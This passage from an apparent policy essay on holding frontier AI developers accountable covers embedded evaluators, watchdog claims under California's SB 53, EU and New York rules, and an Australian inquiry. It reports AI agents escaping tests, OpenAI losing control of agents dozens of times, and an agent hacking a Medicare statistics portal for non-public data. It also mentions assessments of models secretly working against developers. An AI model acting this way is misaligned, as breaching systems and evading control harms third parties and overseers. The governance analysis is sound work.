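| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months, mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
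| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

This is much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same article that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

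Some limits on access are reasonable at first, since even employees rarely see everything. But the choice of subjects is harder to defend. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the part of the work closest to an audit. Assessors could find a dangerous flaw in a model without checking whether managers had ignored a warning about it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues more broadly that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors investigate and gives each one different terms. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published agreements support this criticism.

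The publication rules have improved in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The rule for conversations is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers would not learn what it was.

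Staff must also feel safe talking to assessors. Early in October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. He said publicly that the company had fired him over how he communicated with METR, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that all three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer who hears about them may hesitate to tell an assessor anything that OpenAI has not cleared.

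### The three marks

**Universality** is poor. Anthropic and OpenAI have made the most detailed arrangements for embedded evaluators, and even OpenAI's four assessors work under different terms. The accord promises audits of only its six signatories. A person harmed by a model cannot order an audit, choose its questions or require an auditor to hear their evidence. A common standard would make the rules more equal, and a statutory duty could extend them to more companies.

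An audit has little **enforceability** of its own. In Gujarat, the auditors' findings went to a regulator with the power to close plants. METR had no such regulator to act on its findings, and it needed OpenAI's consent for access. An auditor can still damage a developer's reputation by publishing negative findings, if its contract allows it.

**Public visibility** varies more than either of the other marks. The METR investigation gave readers far more information than a certificate would have, including a frank description of its own limits. Transluce, however, may not publish what it learns about OpenAI's internal models, the models outsiders know least about. Auditors can see things the public never could, so even a heavily redacted report may be worth having, though its value depends on whether the auditor was free to say what was missing.

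## Civil-society scrutiny

An auditor needs a developer's consent to enter its offices or read its records. Campaign groups, journalists, academics and employees acting as citizens can examine a developer without consent, but they usually see much less and cannot order it to do anything. They exert pressure by finding information, publicising it, and persuading someone who can penalise the developer, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer, to act. The last step is usually the hardest. A newspaper can show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but little may follow if the regulator has no staff to investigate and customers do not mind.

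### The boomerang pattern

The best-known account of how weak groups recruit powerful allies comes from *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), by the American political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. In their theory, as summarised in E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*, local activists whose government blocks them turn to international non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The NGOs then rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on that government. Keck and Sikkink compared this to a boomerang because the demand leaves the country and comes back from outside.

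The military government that took power in Argentina in 1976 abducted and secretly killed thousands of people. The victims' relatives got almost no help from the courts, but they and local human-rights groups passed testimony to Amnesty International and other organisations abroad. The United States cut its military aid, and in 1979 Argentina admitted investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, who heard thousands of complaints. Unlike the relatives, the United States had some power over the generals, because they wanted its weapons and loans.

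The pattern would work a little differently against an AI developer. Suppose a consumer group in Kenya finds that an American model gives wrong doses of medicine when people ask in Swahili, and that no Kenyan authority can compel the developer to respond. The group sends its evidence to an organisation in California, which takes it to the state's attorney general. Because the attorney general's job is to protect Californians, the organisation may have to argue that the company misled customers in California, and the Kenyan patients could get publicity but no remedy.

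*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) also describes campaigns that start with international NGOs, which meet an obstacle in international policy and then recruit local activists to help them. It is less certain that these campaigns represent local interests and answer to them, though people tend to assume this of any campaign with local members. If the Californian organisation had decided to demand a ban on the model before looking for Kenyan patients to support it, the press conference might look the same. It would be more informative to know who first raised the problem and whether the Kenyans could have changed the demand.

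### A public audit of face recognition

Researchers made an early attempt to measure what happens when outsiders publicly name AI companies. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii sold the products as online services, so the researchers could test them without special access. They tested the products on photographs of members of parliament from six countries. The products misclassified about 1 percent of white men but as many as 35 percent of darker-skinned women.

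In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it.

| Measure | Companies named in the first audit (IBM, Microsoft, Megvii) | Companies not named (Amazon, Kairos) |
|---|---|---|
| Error for darker-skinned women in the first audit | Up to 35% | Not measured |
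| The same error in August 2018 | 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower | 31.4% and 22.5% |
| Error for all faces in August 2018 | 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points lower | 8.7% and 6.6% |

The named companies improved a great deal, though not equally. IBM's product still misclassified about 17 percent of darker-skinned women, closer to Kairos's error rate than to Microsoft's, which had fallen below 2 percent for the same group.

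The comparison has a serious gap because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time. Amazon's error for darker-skinned women could have fallen from 50 percent to 31 percent over the same period, and the study would not show it. The researchers also did not choose at random which companies to name, and the named ones may already have been working on the problem. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the study does not prove that the audit caused the changes. The study does show that the companies could reduce the errors. Microsoft later described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing. This makes it more plausible that the audit had an effect, although it is the company's own account.

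A better experiment would secretly test ten companies, publish the results of five chosen at random, and test all ten again. If the average error fell from 30 to 10 percent among the named companies and from 30 to 20 percent among the others, naming would account for about half of the named companies' improvement. The experiment could still underestimate the effect of naming, since an unnamed company may read about its rivals and fix its own product before the second test.

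Amazon disputed the second audit's methods when it came out. In June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said that it would not sell the technology to American police without a federal law. The credit is hard to divide, since the audits had given critics solid evidence but the protests probably had more to do with the timing. The demand had also changed. Some critics now opposed any police use of face recognition, and for them a more accurate product could even be worse.

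Outsiders can measure an error rate unusually easily. Anyone with a set of photographs and a modest budget could repeat the face-recognition test, but using a chatbot does not reveal how well its developer protects the model's weights. Outsiders who want to judge a frontier developer's safety practices therefore depend much more on what the company publishes.

### Ratings and trackers

A published rating turns scattered information into a comparison that journalists, customers and employees can use. Examples include Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the July 2025 edition, the institute used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on 33 indicators for seven companies. A panel of outside experts then graded each company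 in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that might surpass human abilities. Google DeepMind replied that the index did not take all of its safety work into account. That is a fair objection to any rating that relies largely on public documents, but the company could partly fix this by publishing more.

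The grades also depend more on judgement than the face recognition error rates do. A panel that worries mainly about human extinction will probably mark a company differently from one that worries about fraud or lost jobs. The institute had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so it had taken a position on the industry before it began grading. Using outside experts and publishing the indicators reduces this problem, since a critic can reweight the areas and see whether the companies' ranking changes. The ranking is probably more useful than the letters, because "C+" has no fixed meaning for a safety programme.

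A tracker follows the same company over time. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog group, has run one that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and another that checked which signatories of the Seoul commitments had published the frameworks they promised. The first makes it harder for a company to weaken a promise quietly, because it keeps a record of the old text. A tracker works best when a promise specifies a date or a definite act, since it is much easier to show that a framework is missing than to show that it is bad.

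Neither tool comes with a penalty. A low grade might persuade an engineer to turn down a job offer or a hospital to choose another supplier, but the company may conclude that most of its customers will never hear about it.

### The Midas Project's claims against OpenAI

A tracker becomes more powerful if the promise it follows is legally binding. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires major developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify that they do so. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Outside groups therefore do some of the work an inspector might otherwise do.

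The Midas Project made its first claim under the law in February 2026, days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group compared two of OpenAI's own documents, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and its framework required special safeguards to prevent models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign in the model's safety report that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release.

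OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. From its tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

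The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model, and it has the better argument about timing. A company is hardly bound by a promise if it can decide what the promise means once keeping it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's reading of the rule does have some merit, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer opportunities to sabotage anything.

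In September the Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. The new claims concerned another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had adopted in May. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, explains that the framework requires OpenAI to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project could not find these levels in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

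OpenAI again said that it was complying. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. The Midas Project answered that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk that had become most pressing after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July. This second dispute is easier to check than the first because anyone can see whether the published document contains the levels. Although they are absent, OpenAI may still have assigned them internally, and only someone with access to its records could settle that.

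None of the Midas Project's claims has led to a public ruling or fine so far. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit rests on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to a community. The suit therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI followed its frameworks.

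California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta blaming what he describes as a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

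The state's investigation also shows that outsiders alone cannot force a company to disclose information. Bonta's office served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on OpenAI at the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) also invited anyone with information about such incidents to come forward. By the time it sued, the office had learned from OpenAI that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A campaign group could have asked for the same figure, but OpenAI would have had no duty to answer.

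Civil-society groups can also go to court themselves. A few days before California sued OpenAI, the consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to the Russian trade site Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026). They asked for a halt to further AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems. Unlike a rating or tracker, a court could order such a halt, but only if the groups persuade it that they are entitled to sue and that the law provides that remedy.

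### Employees who speak out

Employees can supply the information that campaign groups lack. On 4 June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, some of them anonymously. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reports their argument that AI companies know a great deal about their models' abilities and the weaknesses of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. The staff argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from filling this gap. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks did not yet involve any.

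The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid risk-related criticism and to let staff criticise openly. They also wanted an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They said employees should be free to take their concerns to the public until such a channel existed. They accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, so their demand was more moderate than a general right to leak.

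OpenAI replied that staff could use internal channels such as an anonymous hotline and question-and-answer sessions with the board, and that it had to protect its technology from malicious actors. It also said that 92 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used its tools and would not do so if its models were unsafe. The point about malicious actors is reasonable, but the argument about customers is weak because companies also buy useful products that carry risks for other people. The internal channels did not meet the signatories' main demand, which was to be able to reach someone outside the company.

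In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The publicity led the company to apologise within days and begin releasing former staff from the promises. It probably acted quickly because AI developers compete hard for skilled engineers and so have a strong reason to keep their trust. Outsiders harmed by a developer's models do not have this leverage.

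Letters such as *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees published in July 2026, show the public that informed people are worried. They cannot include all the evidence behind the worry, so readers have to decide how far to trust the signatories. A whistleblower who reveals a particular test result or an ignored warning gives outsiders something they can check, but takes a much greater personal risk.

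### Whom campaign groups answer to

People who demand accountability from AI companies also have to say whom they themselves answer to. Campaign groups answer to their funders and members, most of the influential groups are in rich countries, and nobody elected them. As a result, their campaigns can harm outsiders, as Greenpeace's campaign against fur sealing did.

Money can affect what a group asks for. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) describes how advocacy groups have become more like businesses to secure funding. They spend more time on administration and tend to moderate their demands. About 130 countries also restrict NGOs' access to foreign funds. A group in a poor country may have few donors at home, so such a restriction can silence it while a group in California continues as before. Members of international networks also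 disagree about who sets the agenda and who gets to take part.

Counting members does not settle which civil-society groups speak for the public. CitizenGo, a conservative campaign organisation, has 18 million members and campaigns in more than a dozen languages, using methods that resemble those of progressive groups. It spent millions of dollars opposing what it calls "gender ideology" in Europe. Its supporters and opponents could both claim to speak for civil society.

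One reply, in line with Steffek's view of civil society, is that a watchdog does not have to represent anyone. Whether the Midas Project's claim about missing risk levels is true does not depend on who pays its staff, and readers can check it against OpenAI's documents. On this view, people should judge a watchdog by whether it gets its facts right, whether it explains its methods and whether it corrects its mistakes, as Greenpeace eventually did over Brent Spar.

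This reply is convincing for factual claims, but campaign groups also decide which facts to look for. If ten groups in San Francisco all depend on donors who worry about AI-made pandemics, their reports may all be accurate without any of them mentioning the wrong doses in Swahili. The best remedy would be more watchdogs in more places, since elections within those groups would not bring in anyone from Kenya. A group that negotiates a settlement or tells a government what "the public" wants is also acting for other people, and it needs some evidence that they agree.

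Companies can use questions about funding against their critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed two advocacy groups, the Midas Project and Encode, in its legal dispute with Elon Musk, and asked about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. The groups denied that he was and saw the demands as intimidation. It is fair to ask watchdogs who funds them, and most should publish the answer without being asked. But responding to a legal demand from one of the world's richest AI companies can take up a small group's time and money, even if the group has nothing to hide.

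### Proposals for contesting decisions

Developers sometimes seek public input. Anthropic, for example, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that such exercises disperse much power, because the company chooses the participants and the questions and can ignore the answers. Seeking agreement can also hide that some people were overruled or never included. Cohen and Suzor therefore propose "public contestability", in which outsiders can collectively challenge a company's decisions and the company has to respond.

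They set three conditions for this: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and information must come from independent sources. Suppose a developer lets its chatbot act as a counsellor for teenagers. Parents who object would first need to find each other and pool their money and complaints. Someone other than the managers who approved the feature would have to judge the objection. The parents would also need evidence not selected by the company, such as an outside study of the chatbot's conversations. Without it, they might have little to say, even if they were well organised and had a neutral judge.

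Cohen and Suzor suggest several ways to meet the conditions, including collective bargaining over data, audits, and a division of powers within companies that combine a non-profit with a business. They also want some protest to remain outside official channels. Activists in San Francisco have put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, and no complaints procedure could serve the same purpose. Cohen and Suzor's proposal is strongest as a test of company consultations, but dividing power is the condition a company is least likely to meet voluntarily. A developer can fund a users' group and publish data without giving up control, but an independent judge could overrule it.

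Venturini and Meira (2026) make a more international proposal in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*. Both work for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights group, and they wrote after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. They argue that companies can avoid scrutiny because they have no legal presence in some countries and face widely differing rules in the others. They add that many governments are weaker than the companies they bargain with, and that nobody collects evidence of harm along the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres.

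One proposal is for a permanent international mechanism to document harms from AI. The UN already has an independent scientific panel on AI, but scientists need time to reach agreement, and people in one town may notice a problem years before it appears in a global dataset. For instance, a new data centre may do much more damage where water is already scarce. Unions, journalists and local groups would receive independent funding and use shared standards for recording what they find. They would submit their evidence through formal channels to international bodies, including the UN's human-rights bodies.

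Such a mechanism could help the Kenyan consumer group. The group's evidence on Swahili might match reports from Tanzania and Uganda, which would make it harder for the developer to dismiss the errors as isolated. Someone would have to check the submissions, though, or a rival company could plant false ones. The greater weakness is that UN human-rights bodies mostly issue recommendations. The mechanism would make harms easier to find and publicise, but states would still have to impose the consequences, and the state with the most power over the developer might not want to.

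### The three marks

**Universality.** Civil-society groups can examine any developer, including one that has signed no commitment and allows no audit. In practice their coverage is selective. They concentrate on famous companies, and the first face-recognition audit left out Amazon and Kairos. Anyone can complain publicly, but a person without contacts, money or English will find it much harder to be heard. Groups also choose their own standards, so two companies may face very different treatment for similar conduct.

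**Enforceability** depends almost entirely on regulators and courts. Ratings, trackers and letters cannot force a developer to accept a penalty, and the Midas Project's claims have not led to any known fine. A group can still make enforcement more likely by giving a regulator or court a well-prepared case, though how much this achieves depends on the law and on whether officials decide to act.

Civil-society scrutiny does best on public visibility. Anyone could follow the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, read OpenAI's documents and judge its reply. But groups outside a company mostly rely on what it has published or what its employees are willing to reveal, so they may never see the most serious failures.

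## Laws, regulators and international bodies

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not just a promise, because California had made developers' published safety frameworks binding. A statute can also give inspectors a right to see records and let courts impose fines. But most of the people frontier AI affects had no vote on any such statute. The legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury suggests that a rule might still be public from their point of view because of how officials make and apply it.

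### Publicness as a quality of law

Global administrative law consists of the principles and procedures that apply to bodies regulating across borders, such as UN agencies, networks of national officials and private standard-setters. Many of these bodies do not get their authority from a state, and no single court reviews them all. In *The Concept of ‘Law’ in Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury (2009) asks when these bodies' rules deserve to count as law.

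Kingsbury starts from the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that law rests on social facts. In Hart's theory, the officials of a legal system share a "rule of recognition", a practice that determines which sources can make law. British judges, for example, treat an Act of Parliament as law whether or not they like it. Kingsbury finds no such rule that covers the whole of global governance, and he thinks a recognised source is no longer enough. In his view, modern law must also have "publicness", which means that it is presented as coming from the whole society and dealing with matters that concern the society as such. He therefore holds that a body takes on the commitments of public law when it calls its rules law or uses legal methods to win acceptance for them.

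He lists five principles that make this idea more concrete. The last column of the table shows how they apply to an invented case in which a regulator orders a developer to withdraw a model.

| Principle | What it requires | What the regulator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Officials act within the rules of the system | Point to a legal power to order the withdrawal |
| Rationality | They give reasons and, where necessary, a factual record | Explain which test results it relied on |
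| Proportionality | The means fit the end | Consider whether restricting one feature would be enough |
| Rule of law | They follow accepted procedures for deliberating and deciding | Hear the developer before it decides |
| Human rights | They respect certain basic rights | Avoid reading users' private conversations without good cause |

We can judge how seriously a body takes these principles by whether it gives reasons for its decisions, lets someone else review them, and makes its rules and proceedings public, none of which requires a world electorate.

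Such practices can protect outsiders, as a trade dispute over shrimp shows. The United States banned shrimp from India because Indian vessels did not meet American rules for protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of the ban but objected to how American officials had applied it. They had not given India proper notice, a chance to contest their findings in advance, or a reasoned decision it could challenge. In Kingsbury's reading, the requirements of publicness protected the affected Indian interests as well as American citizens. India still had no say in what Congress enacted, but it could claim a hearing and an explanation.

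Kingsbury treats publicness as a matter of degree. A court or regulator often has to decide how much weight to give another body's rule, and publicness matters more when that body has a weak legal basis. A national court might give some weight to an AI safety standard if its writers had published drafts and answered objections, but it would have little reason to respect one that six companies had agreed on in private.

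Kingsbury also leaves room for secrecy. Following the philosopher Immanuel Kant, he applies the test of publicity to the principle behind an action, not to every detail. Arms-control inspectors can keep a chemical plant's commercial secrets under a publicly known rule. By contrast, the International Monetary Fund keeps much of its advice to borrowing countries secret, and Kingsbury observes that the Fund seems to accept that such advice cannot easily create law.

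Private rules are the hardest case for Kingsbury. Merchants who trade across borders can sign contracts that refer to their own association's standard terms and send disputes to their own arbitrators. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner regards the result as law, although no state made it. Kingsbury replies that such specialised communities are barely accessible to civil society or even to most educated people, and that outsiders often cannot tell who really decides. He counts such "private ordering" as law only where it engages with the regulatory work of public institutions.

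Technical standards are an example of this engagement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is not a government, but under WTO rules a country's technical restriction on imports is presumed lawful if it follows an international standard. This gives ISO standards a legal effect that their drafters could not have given them. The WTO has also issued a code of good practice for making such standards, which gives it some influence over how the drafters work.

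On this view, a developer's safety framework is private ordering until a statute requires the developer to follow it. The White House accord has a weaker connection to public authority, because officials helped write it but no regulator applies it.

### A law without its public

In *The Concept of 'Law' in Global Administrative Law*, a reply to Kingsbury's article of the same title, the legal scholar Ming-Sung Kuo (2009) thinks that Kingsbury uses the word "public" without connecting it to a people. Kuo identifies two steps in Kingsbury's argument. Kingsbury first adds publicness to Hart's theory as something already present in legal practice. He then attaches publicness to the regulator itself, which lets him avoid saying which group of people each regulator belongs to.

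Kuo objects that the first move needs the people whom the second leaves out, because publicness can be part of legal practice only if the participants feel bound by it. He argues that this feeling grows in a community with a shared history. Kuo borrows the American legal scholar Robert Cover's distinction between a "jurisgenerative" community, which creates legal meaning, and "jurispathic" law, which cuts that process off. He considers Kingsbury's theory jurispathic. National parliaments ratify the treaties that set up some global bodies, but Kuo considers this a flimsy form of democratic control. He adds that outside the state, only people with privileged information can act as informed citizens.

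Suppose a panel of technical experts approves AI models for fifty countries, publishes its reasons, hears from the developers and accepts court review. Kingsbury could call the panel public, but Kuo would ask who had argued about the standards before the experts applied them. A nurse in one of those countries may never have heard of the panel, while a few companies and specialist NGOs read every draft. If a second panel reached a different verdict on the same model, Kingsbury's approach would leave lawyers to work out whose rules applied. Kuo complains that this treats a clash between regulators as a mere error of interpretation, and he calls the result a "post-public" idea of legitimacy.

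Kingsbury acknowledges that a public body often does not adequately represent the relevant public. It may consult its own people carefully and then take a decision that mainly affects others. He still prefers to work with institutions because lawyers can identify them. Self-determination in international law followed a similar approach, applying to colonial territories with arbitrary borders rather than to peoples. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, since those borders left many peoples in states they would not have chosen.

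Kuo has the better argument about democracy. Reasons and review do not give the nurse a part in making a rule, and anyone who claims that law comes from "the whole society" should be able to say which society that is. But accountability requires less than that. If a model gives the nurse dangerous advice, she needs someone who must answer her complaint. Procedures of Kingsbury's kind can provide this if the law lets her use them, although in the shrimp case they were used by a government with trade lawyers.

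### How statutes turn promises into duties

The European Union's AI Act makes many of these procedures legally binding for frontier AI. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before the duties began into compliance. The Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

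Under the EU AI Act, the strictest duties for AI models apply to those that could pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These requirements turn several promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 into legal duties.

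The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, whereas METR needed OpenAI's consent for everything it saw. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an invented developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is

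0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the turnover were only €200 million, 3 percent would be €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. When setting the fine, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

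The Commission must hear the developer before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. These protections give the developer most of what Kingsbury asks for, but the public gets less. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but the detailed technical documentation goes to officials, who must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint with the AI Office against its developer. An ordinary person can complain to a national authority that someone has broken the Act, but that authority does not supervise the models themselves.

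Rost rated the Act "strained" partly because member states were slow to appoint their authorities. The delay matters less for general-purpose models, since the Commission supervises them directly. But the Commission has held its enforcement powers only since August, so there is little record of how it uses them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, depends more on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and issue a report with each new model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and states how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in its main features.

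| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties for the most powerful models | Large developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What must they publish? | A summary of the training content | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework |
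| How fast must they report a serious incident? | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Who enforces the law? | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| What is the maximum fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
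| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a developer may rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making an important change. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2025, its critics had no right to an explanation. SB 53 gives them that right, but does not require the explanation to be good. A company may also redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

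The law also helps some of the employees who signed the 2024 open letter. It protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety or a breach of the statute. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, but reporting one does not entitle them to a remedy.

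The American fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.005 percent of a $20 billion turnover, and a developer that saves $10 million by skipping a test would still profit even if the state caught it every time. Fines for several violations would add up to more, and being found to have broken a safety law might hurt a company's reputation. Still, under the deterrence condition, the European fine is the only one of the three that could outweigh a large commercial gain by itself.

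Two Californian bills from 2025 proposed ways to oversee AI auditors. Under SB 813, the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers, and the bill's original version gave certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. That protection could have drawn more companies into the scheme, but it would also have given them more reason to choose a lenient certifier. A victim might then have found it harder to win damages because of a certificate she had no chance to challenge. AB 1405 was more modest, but it would have created a public register of AI auditors and given outsiders a way to report an auditor's misconduct.

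All these laws depend heavily on how they define an incident. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into a foreign government's website and read some unpublished statistics, the break-in would probably not meet that definition. Even if it did, the developer would have to tell officials in California but would not have to tell the foreign government.

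### The Medicare breach in Australia

Such a break-in happened in June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent first failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took public and non-public data.

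| Date in Australia (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
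| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for new laws |
| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of emails and text messages |

OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

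The joint parliamentary committee on AI held its hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, from the United States. A separate Senate inquiry had also asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear. Its chair, Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, spoke of a summons, but her spokesman said the two men had received written requests, according to Al Bayan's *تحقيق أسترالي مع «أوبن إيه.آي» و«أنثروبيك»*.

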